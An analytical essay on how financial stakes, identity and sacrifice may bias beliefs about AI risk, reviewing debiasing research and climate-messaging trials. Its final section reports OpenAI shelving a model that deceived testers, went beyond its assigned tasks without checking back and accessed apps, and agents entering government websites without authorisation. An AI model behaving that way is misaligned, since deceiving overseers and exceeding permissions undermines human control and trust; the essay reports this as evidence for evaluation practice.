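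Status and identity could influence even someone who is already rich. A manager who voices serious doubts may lose the respect of the team he has spent years building. A researcher who thinks of her work as a gift to medicine would have to think of herself differently if she decided that it might kill people. Either of them might find the reassuring arguments more interesting without calculating anything.

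Public statements fit this account only loosely. Truong and colleagues classified 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. Technology executives' odds of reaching a pessimistic rather than a neutral conclusion were about a third lower than academics', a difference that would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Executives were no more likely than academics to be optimistic. They also have commercial reasons to watch what they say on a popular podcast, so even a firmer result might reflect discretion more than belief. People had less reason to be discreet in the surveys of AI experts described earlier, which found no clear sign that working in industry lowers estimates of catastrophic risk.

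### Reasons to see too much

Safety researchers also have motives that could bias them, since their grants, jobs and reputations may depend on other people taking the danger seriously. A researcher who announced that the problem was minor might have to find a new field, and would disappoint colleagues who admired his foresight. Nuclear analysts censored themselves when they expected trouble from funders, and there is no reason to think people funded to study AI risk are immune to the same pressure. Their high estimates of the risk don't show that this pressure has biased them, though, because people who are already worried are more likely to choose the work.

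A person's financial motive to keep a belief about AI risk depends on how much they would lose by changing their mind. A common reply is that anyone who wanted to get rich would not go into AI safety, which is true but doesn't address that loss. Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 at an AI company and could earn $400,000 elsewhere, while a writer on AI risk earns $120,000 and could earn $60,000 elsewhere. The engineer would lose more money, but the writer would lose half his income. A safety researcher who knows how to train large models, on the other hand, could probably earn far more at an AI company, and she could take the job with a clear conscience if she decided that the danger was small. Her financial incentive is therefore the opposite of the writer's, though both of them work on safety.

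Companies might also exaggerate the danger, the reverse of an oil company that publicly doubts its own climate forecasts. A system that could threaten humanity sounds capable enough to be useful to customers, so a warning can also serve as an advertisement. Some of the optimists in the podcast study argued that people can use fear of doom to control regulation. A large company might welcome rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. But the same warnings may frighten customers and bring regulation that the company doesn't want, so it isn't obvious that they are profitable. Even if they are, the profit would explain what companies say in public, not what their researchers believe.

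### The flood that never came

Someone who has given up a well-paid job because they think AI is dangerous has another reason to keep believing it, since otherwise the sacrifice was pointless. The most famous evidence that people defend beliefs this way comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who thought she received messages from extraterrestrials. The messages predicted that a great flood would strike North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers beforehand. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her leading followers, lost his job at a university health centre after trying to convert his student patients.

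Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message, that God had spared the world because her group had spread so much light. According to the book, the members had shunned publicity but now sought it eagerly. Festinger and his colleagues had predicted this. They thought that deeply committed believers who had other believers around them would respond to the failure of their belief by trying to convert outsiders, because each convert would reassure them that they had been right.

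*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) used newly unsealed archives to argue that this story is false and that its authors knew it. The group had been looking for converts well before December. Laughead had sent two press releases and spread Martin's ideas through a discussion group that he and his wife ran. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its attempts to win converts stopped.

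The researchers also interfered with the people they were studying. The researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and one observer pretended to receive psychic messages. Even if the members had behaved exactly as the book claims, it would be hard to tell whether they were defending their belief or responding to encouragement from people they took for fellow believers.

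Later research on other groups had already cast doubt on the book's conclusion. Kelly cites a study of a Pentecostal group that showed no burst of recruiting after its predicted apocalypse did not happen, and another of a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions harmed recruitment. Some scholars had concluded that religious groups usually survive such failures, but groups that survive are much easier to study than those that disappear.

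The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly had focused too narrowly on recruiting. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after 1954, and Martin later claimed to channel both Jesus and extraterrestrials. Her retraction was also incomplete, since she suggested that the promised ascent might have been spiritual, though she later conceded that nobody can predict such events to the day. Kelly counts only belief in the failed prophecy and its reinterpretation, not general belief in UFOs or psychic powers. On the facts both men describe, people gave up a prediction that had plainly failed and kept vaguer beliefs that no single event could refute. We would expect this if, as Kunda argues, people believe what they want only as far as reason permits.

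Gulyas also doubts that a flawed study undermines the whole idea of cognitive dissonance, which laboratory work such as the forbidden-toy experiments supports. But the case is now poor evidence that people who have made sacrifices for a belief hold it more strongly after events prove them wrong.

Laughead's case is not a close match for AI risk. Most forecasts of an AI catastrophe set no date when everyone will know whether they have failed, so a person who left a career over the danger could believe in it for decades without having to explain away a failed prediction. The students who expected to prepare hard for a test, and rated their own chance of having to take it higher, are a closer parallel because they had not been proved wrong either. Still, Laughead believed the prophecy before he lost his job, and people who resign over AI presumably fear it before they resign, so a past sacrifice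 might help to sustain such a fear but can't have created it.

### Accusations on both sides

The podcast guests sometimes used psychology to explain why others disagreed with them. Truong and colleagues list six pessimistic speakers who blamed complacency or denial, a category that includes motivated reasoning by researchers who find the risks unsettling. Among the optimists, one said that prominent men in science feared losing their status as the cleverest people around. Another compared talk of doom to a new religion, and two said that a century of fiction had taught people to expect robots to take over.

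Most of the argument was about AI itself. Truong and colleagues compared each optimistic argument about extinction with each pessimistic one and found 1,072 pairs that truly conflicted. They used language models to look for the first point of disagreement in each pair. In 37% of cases it was a claim about cause and effect, in 27% a forecast, and in only about 1% a moral judgment. The researchers make no claim about why the speakers held different views, and a transcript could hardly show why, since a biased person and an unbiased one can give the same argument.

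Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, come close to an argument from motive but mostly avoid it. They founded Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate work, and they attack *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They call the book's method closer to theology than to science because Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about beings that do not exist, rely on parables, and make no predictions that today's AI systems could disprove. But they warn that it would be unfair to dismiss everything Yudkowsky and Soares say by calling them religious leaders.

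Readers can examine a theory to see whether it makes testable predictions, but it is much harder to tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares need to believe in it. The same question applies to the founders of Mechanize, whose company depends on continued AI development.

The argument from motive is also too easy to vary. One person says that developers play down the danger because they profit from AI, and another says that safety researchers exaggerate it because they live on grants. People arguing about nuclear power or climate change could make the same accusations by changing a few nouns. An argument that works equally well for either side of any dispute can't show how dangerous AI is. A claim can also be true even if the person making it has a motive to make it.

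### How much to trust an interested witness

Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. An independent expert would call the system safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 20% of the time if it were dangerous, so the expert's reassurance should lower the reader's estimate to about 5%. An employee of the company that built the system might call it safe 98% of the time if it were safe and 70% of the time if it were dangerous, so the employee's reassurance should lower the estimate only to about 15%.

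A warning from the employee, however, should raise the estimate to 79%, compared with 67% for a warning from the independent expert, because the employee had more reason to keep quiet. Bengio's and Hinton's first warnings likewise carried unusual weight because both men had reason to hope that their life's work was harmless. Now that both are publicly known for these warnings, they would find it awkward to retract them, so a retraction would be more informative than another warning. But nobody has measured how much a career in AI biases what people say about its dangers, so the numbers in such a calculation have to be guesses.

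The reasons a person gives deserve to be judged separately from his stake in the conclusion. If an AI company's employee explains how the company tested a system and other people can repeat the tests, his salary hardly matters. It matters most when nobody can check what he says, which is often the case with claims about catastrophic AI risk.

### Judging without direct evidence

Bias can affect judgment more when direct evidence is scarce, as the experiments with electric shocks suggested. Nobody has yet encountered machines more intelligent than people, so there are no past cases to study. Bengio points out that AI researchers are used to controlled experiments, but here they have to extrapolate well beyond their data. Truong and colleagues sorted the causal disagreements about extinction into 63 questions and concluded that experiments or simulations could directly address only a small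 part of them.

The podcast guests were also much less likely to stay neutral about extinction than about jobs. Only 13 of 82 conclusions about extinction were neutral, compared with 17 of 30 about employment. Employment has a long history to learn from, and people with less evidence have more reason to suspend judgment, so one might have expected more neutrality about extinction. But guests may raise extinction mainly when they already have strong views on it. Scarce evidence also leaves more room for honest disagreement, because people have to rely more on their starting assumptions.

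Small biases can add up when a question involves many judgments. A person has to choose what to read, decide how convincing it is, remember it later, frame the question and pick which experts to trust. Suppose two people would both put the risk at 10% if they were unbiased, but bias at each of these five steps shifts the odds by 10% towards the answer each prefers. The one who leans towards alarm ends up at 15% and the one who leans towards calm at 6%, though neither has made an error large enough to notice.

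That difference is real but much smaller than the gap between 20% and 0.12% that remained at the end of the 2023 project. Equal and opposite biases could produce that gap only if each shifted the odds by about 70% at every one of the five steps. Different starting assumptions about how quickly the world changes seem more likely to explain most of the gap, although bias may have influenced which assumptions people found natural.

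Knowing someone's motive can at least help us decide where to look for a mistake. Bengio accepted Russell's reasoning in 2019, so a sceptical friend would have learned little by going over it with him again. The friend could instead have asked how he knew that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, since that belief let him carry on.

Barnett and colleagues assume that AI will gain power gradually, which would give developers time to find and fix problems, as engineers did with cars and planes. They point out that language models have become far more controllable over successive versions. The assumption of gradual change suits people who want to keep building AI, so it deserves close scrutiny, especially of whether the same kinds of fixes would work on a system able to resist them. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that engineers will get only one try, which suits people who have spent years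 calling for a halt. A reader could ask them what an AI system would have to do over the next few years to make them less worried.

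## Ways to reduce the effect and how they have fared

No one appears to have run a trial of ways to reduce people's tendency to doubt a risk because it would be costly to act on. Researchers have tested ways to reduce related biases, such as loyalty to a party or defensiveness about health, and some of those methods might also work for this one.

### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one with each conclusion. Students usually think the study whose conclusion they agree with is sounder, and they come away more convinced. Asking one group to be as objective as possible made no difference. Another group showed no such bias when told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way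 if its results had pointed in the other direction.

They may have overcorrected, though, because a surprising result can be a fair reason to doubt a study, as Tappin and colleagues argued about similar experiments. This is less of a problem when the unwelcome thing is a sacrifice, because what Owen the baker would lose by leaving his trade is not evidence about the state of his lungs.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff (1997) tried a similar method on people with money at stake, using the traffic accident lawsuit described earlier. They told participants about the bias and had them list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award was about $4,700, compared with about $21,800 among people who had not done this. 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35%. Telling people about the bias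 without asking for a list had not worked. Participants who were only told about it expected their opponent to be biased but did not correct for their own bias.

Someone who doubts a warning would probably do better to look for only the two best reasons to believe it than to make a long list. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people to think of either two or ten ways a past event could have turned out differently. People who had to find ten became more convinced that the real outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they found the task so hard.

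### Affirmation, payment and practice

Coffee drinkers in an earlier experiment accepted an article about caffeine more readily after self-affirmation, which involved writing about a value that mattered to them. Tracy Epton and colleagues (2015) combined 144 tests of self-affirmation in health research. On average, it raised acceptance of the message by 0.17 of a standard deviation, intentions by 0.14 and behaviour by 0.32. Sweeney and Moyer also found modest benefits for intentions and behaviour in a smaller meta-analysis published the same year.

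The tests of acceptance had about 100 participants each, and a trial of that size would detect an effect of 0.17 only about one time in seven. Behaviour also changed more than acceptance, which is odd if affirmation works by making a warning easier to believe. The tests of behaviour were smaller still, with about 60 people each, so unpublished failures may have inflated the average effect on behaviour. The results are worse in politics. Benjamin Lyons and colleagues (2022) reported studies by separate research teams, which used different exercises and outcomes and consistently found that affirmation had little effect on political attitudes or factual beliefs.

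Paying people for correct answers has worked better. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) found that small payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by more than half. The gap shrank by about 80% when people could also earn something by saying they didn't know. In four experiments with 3,364 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) found that payment reduced partisan bias in judging news headlines by about 30%. Payment may have changed what people reported more than what they believed.

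Nobody could collect a reward for correctly forecasting human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute partly worked around this problem in its 2022 tournament by rewarding people who correctly predicted what other participants would say. But this method rewards knowledge of the prevailing opinion, so it would not penalize a bias that all the participants shared.

Forecasters can also practise on questions that resolve sooner. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a four-year series of tournaments on world politics in which randomly chosen forecasters received less than an hour of training in probability. The training improved their Brier scores by 6% to 11%. In its simplest form, a Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to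 an event that occurs scores 0.3 squared, or 0.09.

Most of those forecasters had nothing to lose by expecting a coup or an election upset, so the trial does not show that training helps people whose careers depend on the answer. It also takes many forecasts to detect a moderate bias from scores. If a forecaster says 20% whenever the true chance is 30%, her average score will be 0.22 instead of the 0.21 she would get by saying 30%. Reliably distinguishing that difference from bad luck would take more than 300 resolved questions, and few people will ever make that many forecasts about the dangers of their own work.

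### Asking whether the number would change if acting were free

The question Lord and colleagues gave their students can be adapted to ask about what a person stands to lose instead of about results. Suppose Ruth trains models at an AI company. She writes down a 4% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, along with her main reasons. Then she imagines that she would lose nothing by acting on a higher number. If she left, somebody would match her salary for as long as she liked, her colleagues would admire her for leaving, and her past research would still count as good work. She estimates the chance again, and this time 9% seems about right.

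Nothing about AI changed between the two answers, so at least one of them is wrong. Ruth can't assume it is the first, because she knew what the exercise was for and may have raised her number because she thought an honest person would. To check, she can imagine that a safety organisation has offered her a job that she badly wants and that only a worried person could accept. If her answer climbs again, her estimates depend on what she imagines wanting, and she would do better to examine her reasons.

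Those are more useful than the numbers. At 4%, Ruth was relying on companies to notice dangerous behaviour in time, but by 9% she no longer was. She can investigate whether companies do notice in time, for instance by finding out how long they took to notice past failures.

The difference matters only if her decision threshold lies between the two answers. If moving to a safety team would be worthwhile above 6%, the two answers lead to different careers. If her threshold is 1%, she should move either way, and if it is 30%, she can stay where she is. Her answer may also stay at 4% when she imagines that the move would require no sacrifice. In that case she may simply think a 4% risk doesn't justify moving, and she can say so without disputing anyone's forecast.

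Nobody seems to have tested this exercise. One weakness is that Ruth remembers her first answer and may repeat it to be consistent. A company could avoid this by asking its staff anonymously and describing the free choice to a random half of them before they gave any number. The difference between the two halves' averages would show whether cost affected the staff as a group, but not whether it affected any individual.

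### Matching the message to the motive

Bayes and colleagues trace political division over climate change to people who put their party's position ahead of accurate information, and they consider whether living through extreme weather might weaken that tendency. Campaigners can also try to change what people want from a message. Bayes, Druckman, Molden and Avery Goods tried this in an earlier experiment on Republicans and found that inducing a motive helped only when the message matched it. For example, a man who has just been thinking about fitting in with other Republicans may respond to news of what they do about the climate, but a summary of the science doesn't address that wish.

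By the same logic, Owen might be more open to the clinic's letter if it came with accounts of bakers who had found decent work elsewhere. This resembles the usual advice to pair a threat with a remedy. Reviews of fear appeals found that warnings work better with a statement about efficacy, but most of that research concerned personal health. Three large trials tested related ideas on climate change.

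*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven messages and exercises among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about diet and emissions on social media. They could then complete up to eight pages of a dull number-searching task, and each completed page paid for a real tree.

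Sinclair and colleagues compared 17 exercises among 7,624 Americans, with around 400 people in each group. Some participants learned how much various actions would reduce emissions, while others imagined a future in which people had or had not dealt with climate change. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues tested another 17 among 31,324 Americans in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026). They collected promises, but also delivered participants' letters to politicians and let participants donate money that the researchers had provided.

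The table shows the largest average gains from the first and third trials. For the second trial, it shows the results of teaching people about the impact of their actions.

| Trial | Belief | Support, intentions and easy actions | Costly action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Belief in climate change up 2.3 on a scale of 100 | Policy support up 2.6 on a scale of 100; willingness to share up 12.1% | No gain in tree planting; four exercises reduced it |
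| Sinclair and colleagues | People thought their actions had more impact | No consistent gain in intentions | No measure |
| Goldwert and colleagues | No measure of belief in climate change | Raising public awareness up 10 points; political advocacy up 6 | Letters up from 41% to about 47%; donations up by 7% of the maximum |

In the 63-country trial, one exercise increased belief the most, another policy support and a third sharing, but all three reduced tree planting. Choosing an exercise by its effect on belief alone would therefore have led to fewer trees being planted. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience, and the reduction doesn't necessarily mean they felt they had done their bit. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five exercises seemed to increase planting, but not any of these three.

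The exercises barely changed belief itself. Participants' belief already averaged about 86 out of 100, which left little room for an increase, and many of the exercises had the most effect on people who were unsure. Hardly anything increased sceptics' support for policy except having them write a letter to a child about what they were doing for the planet.

Sinclair and colleagues' results suggest that teaching people what their actions can achieve isn't enough by itself. People who learned this came to think those actions mattered more, but did not reliably intend to do more. Exercises about the future were better at raising intentions, though people may not do what they intend. In Goldwert and colleagues' control group, which watched a video about tying knots, 65% committed to attending a climate march, but only 22% signed up for a climate organisation's newsletter.

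One of Goldwert and colleagues' messages paired a threat with solutions. It warned of stronger hurricanes and failed harvests, and said that the poor would suffer most. It was less effective than a message that described successful campaigns and promised people that joining in would make them happier. The two messages differed in too many ways to show that fear was the reason. In follow-up experiments, neither building confidence in collective action nor promising happiness worked as well alone, which suggests that the better message needed both parts.

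The increase in letters came from a message that called protecting the environment patriotic, much like the one Kim and colleagues tested with mixed results. With 17 messages and several outcomes, at least one message was likely to appear effective by chance, although this result was stronger than chance usually produces. Goldwert and colleagues found no lasting effect of any message two weeks later, but only a quarter of the participants answered the follow-up, too few to detect a small effect.

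### When the pleasant remedy is not the real one

In Campbell and Kay's study, Republicans were more willing to believe a forecast of warming when they liked the proposed remedy. Campaigners could apply this by leading with a remedy their audience likes, but that remedy may not be the one that works.

Suppose an adviser tells a man that he can halve a 5% risk for 10, when the only remedy that would halve it costs 100. He accepts the 5% and is willing to pay the 10. When he is asked for 100, he refuses, and may decide that she exaggerated the risk as well. He agreed with her for a while, but he will trust her next warning less. The belief she gave him may not have been accurate either, since Kafka and colleagues found that people exaggerate a problem when its remedy suits their politics.

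Someone warning about a risk could mention every remedy that would help and be honest about how much each would achieve. Someone warning about AI, for example, might say that more safety research would remove some of the danger and a halt in development would remove more, if they believe that. Stressing the benefits of acting may not help much. Goldwert and colleagues tested a message about the jobs, growth and better health that climate action could bring, and it was no more effective than a video about knots. However, they measured advocacy, so the message could still have made the problem easier to believe in.

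Reducing what people would actually lose by acting on a risk avoids the difficulty. If the clinic's letter came with two years' pay and a place on a training course, Owen would have less reason to doubt it, and nobody would have misled him. An employer could promise similar support to researchers whose findings might end their own projects. Such schemes would be expensive, and researchers have not yet tested whether they change what people believe.

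### Separating the estimate from the decision

An institution can have one group of people estimate a risk and another decide how to respond. Jeffrey recommended this division of labour for scientists, though Douglas objected that assessors can't avoid making value judgments as they work. In a 1983 report on how federal agencies assess risks, the US National Research Council recommended a clear distinction between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it, but advised against moving the two tasks into separate organisations.

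The best trial of assessors whose pay doesn't depend on their findings comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, auditors were chosen at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These changes made auditors 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

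Auditors who write down a false reading presumably know the true one, so this experiment tested honesty more than belief. It also changed several things at once. Still, an organisation that wants an accurate estimate has to prevent both lying and wishful thinking, and paying assessors the same amount whatever the finding should discourage both. Independent assessors can still have a stake in the answer, as some safety researchers do.

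Deciding in advance what evidence will trigger action has some support from outside the study of risk. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. People tended to decide that whatever qualifications the man had were the important ones, but not when they had to commit to criteria before learning which applicant was which. Similarly, before testing a model, an AI company could write down how often the model may deceive testers and still be fit for release.

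Registered reports apply the same idea to science. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers may choose that format for ideas they are less sure of, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. Managers who dislike a result can get around such a rule by rewriting the threshold or deciding that the test was flawed, unless someone outside the company has a copy of what they promised.

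### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It dropped the release after its researchers raised concerns (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Holding it back was presumably expensive. People expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

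Shortly before, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It had also tightened its thresholds for alignment, or how well a system's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. It held back some larger training runs until it had set higher standards for them, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to allow more safety tests, after finding that the model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

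OpenAI held back a model that fell short of its standards and accepted the loss, as advocates of such rules hope companies will, but other pressures could have led to the same decision. NPR reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI had just admitted that some of its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the industry leaders calling for a slowdown. An agent that deceives its users is also a poor product, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold the model back. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new model to sell.

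The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked, since NPR calls the decision a delay, not a cancellation. The finding was also unusually hard to dispute because OpenAI's researchers had watched the model misbehave, whereas nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe. The case doesn't test independent assessors, because the company's own researchers raised the concerns.

Suppose a company with firm rules would hold back a model like this 80% of the time, and a company without them would do so 50% of the time under the same outside pressure. Someone who started out 50% confident that OpenAI's rules were firm should be only 62% confident after seeing it hold the model back. To learn more, researchers would need a full list of the models that companies have tested, with the results and the thresholds set beforehand. The most informative cases would be models that failed and went on sale anyway,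 which companies have little reason to publicise.
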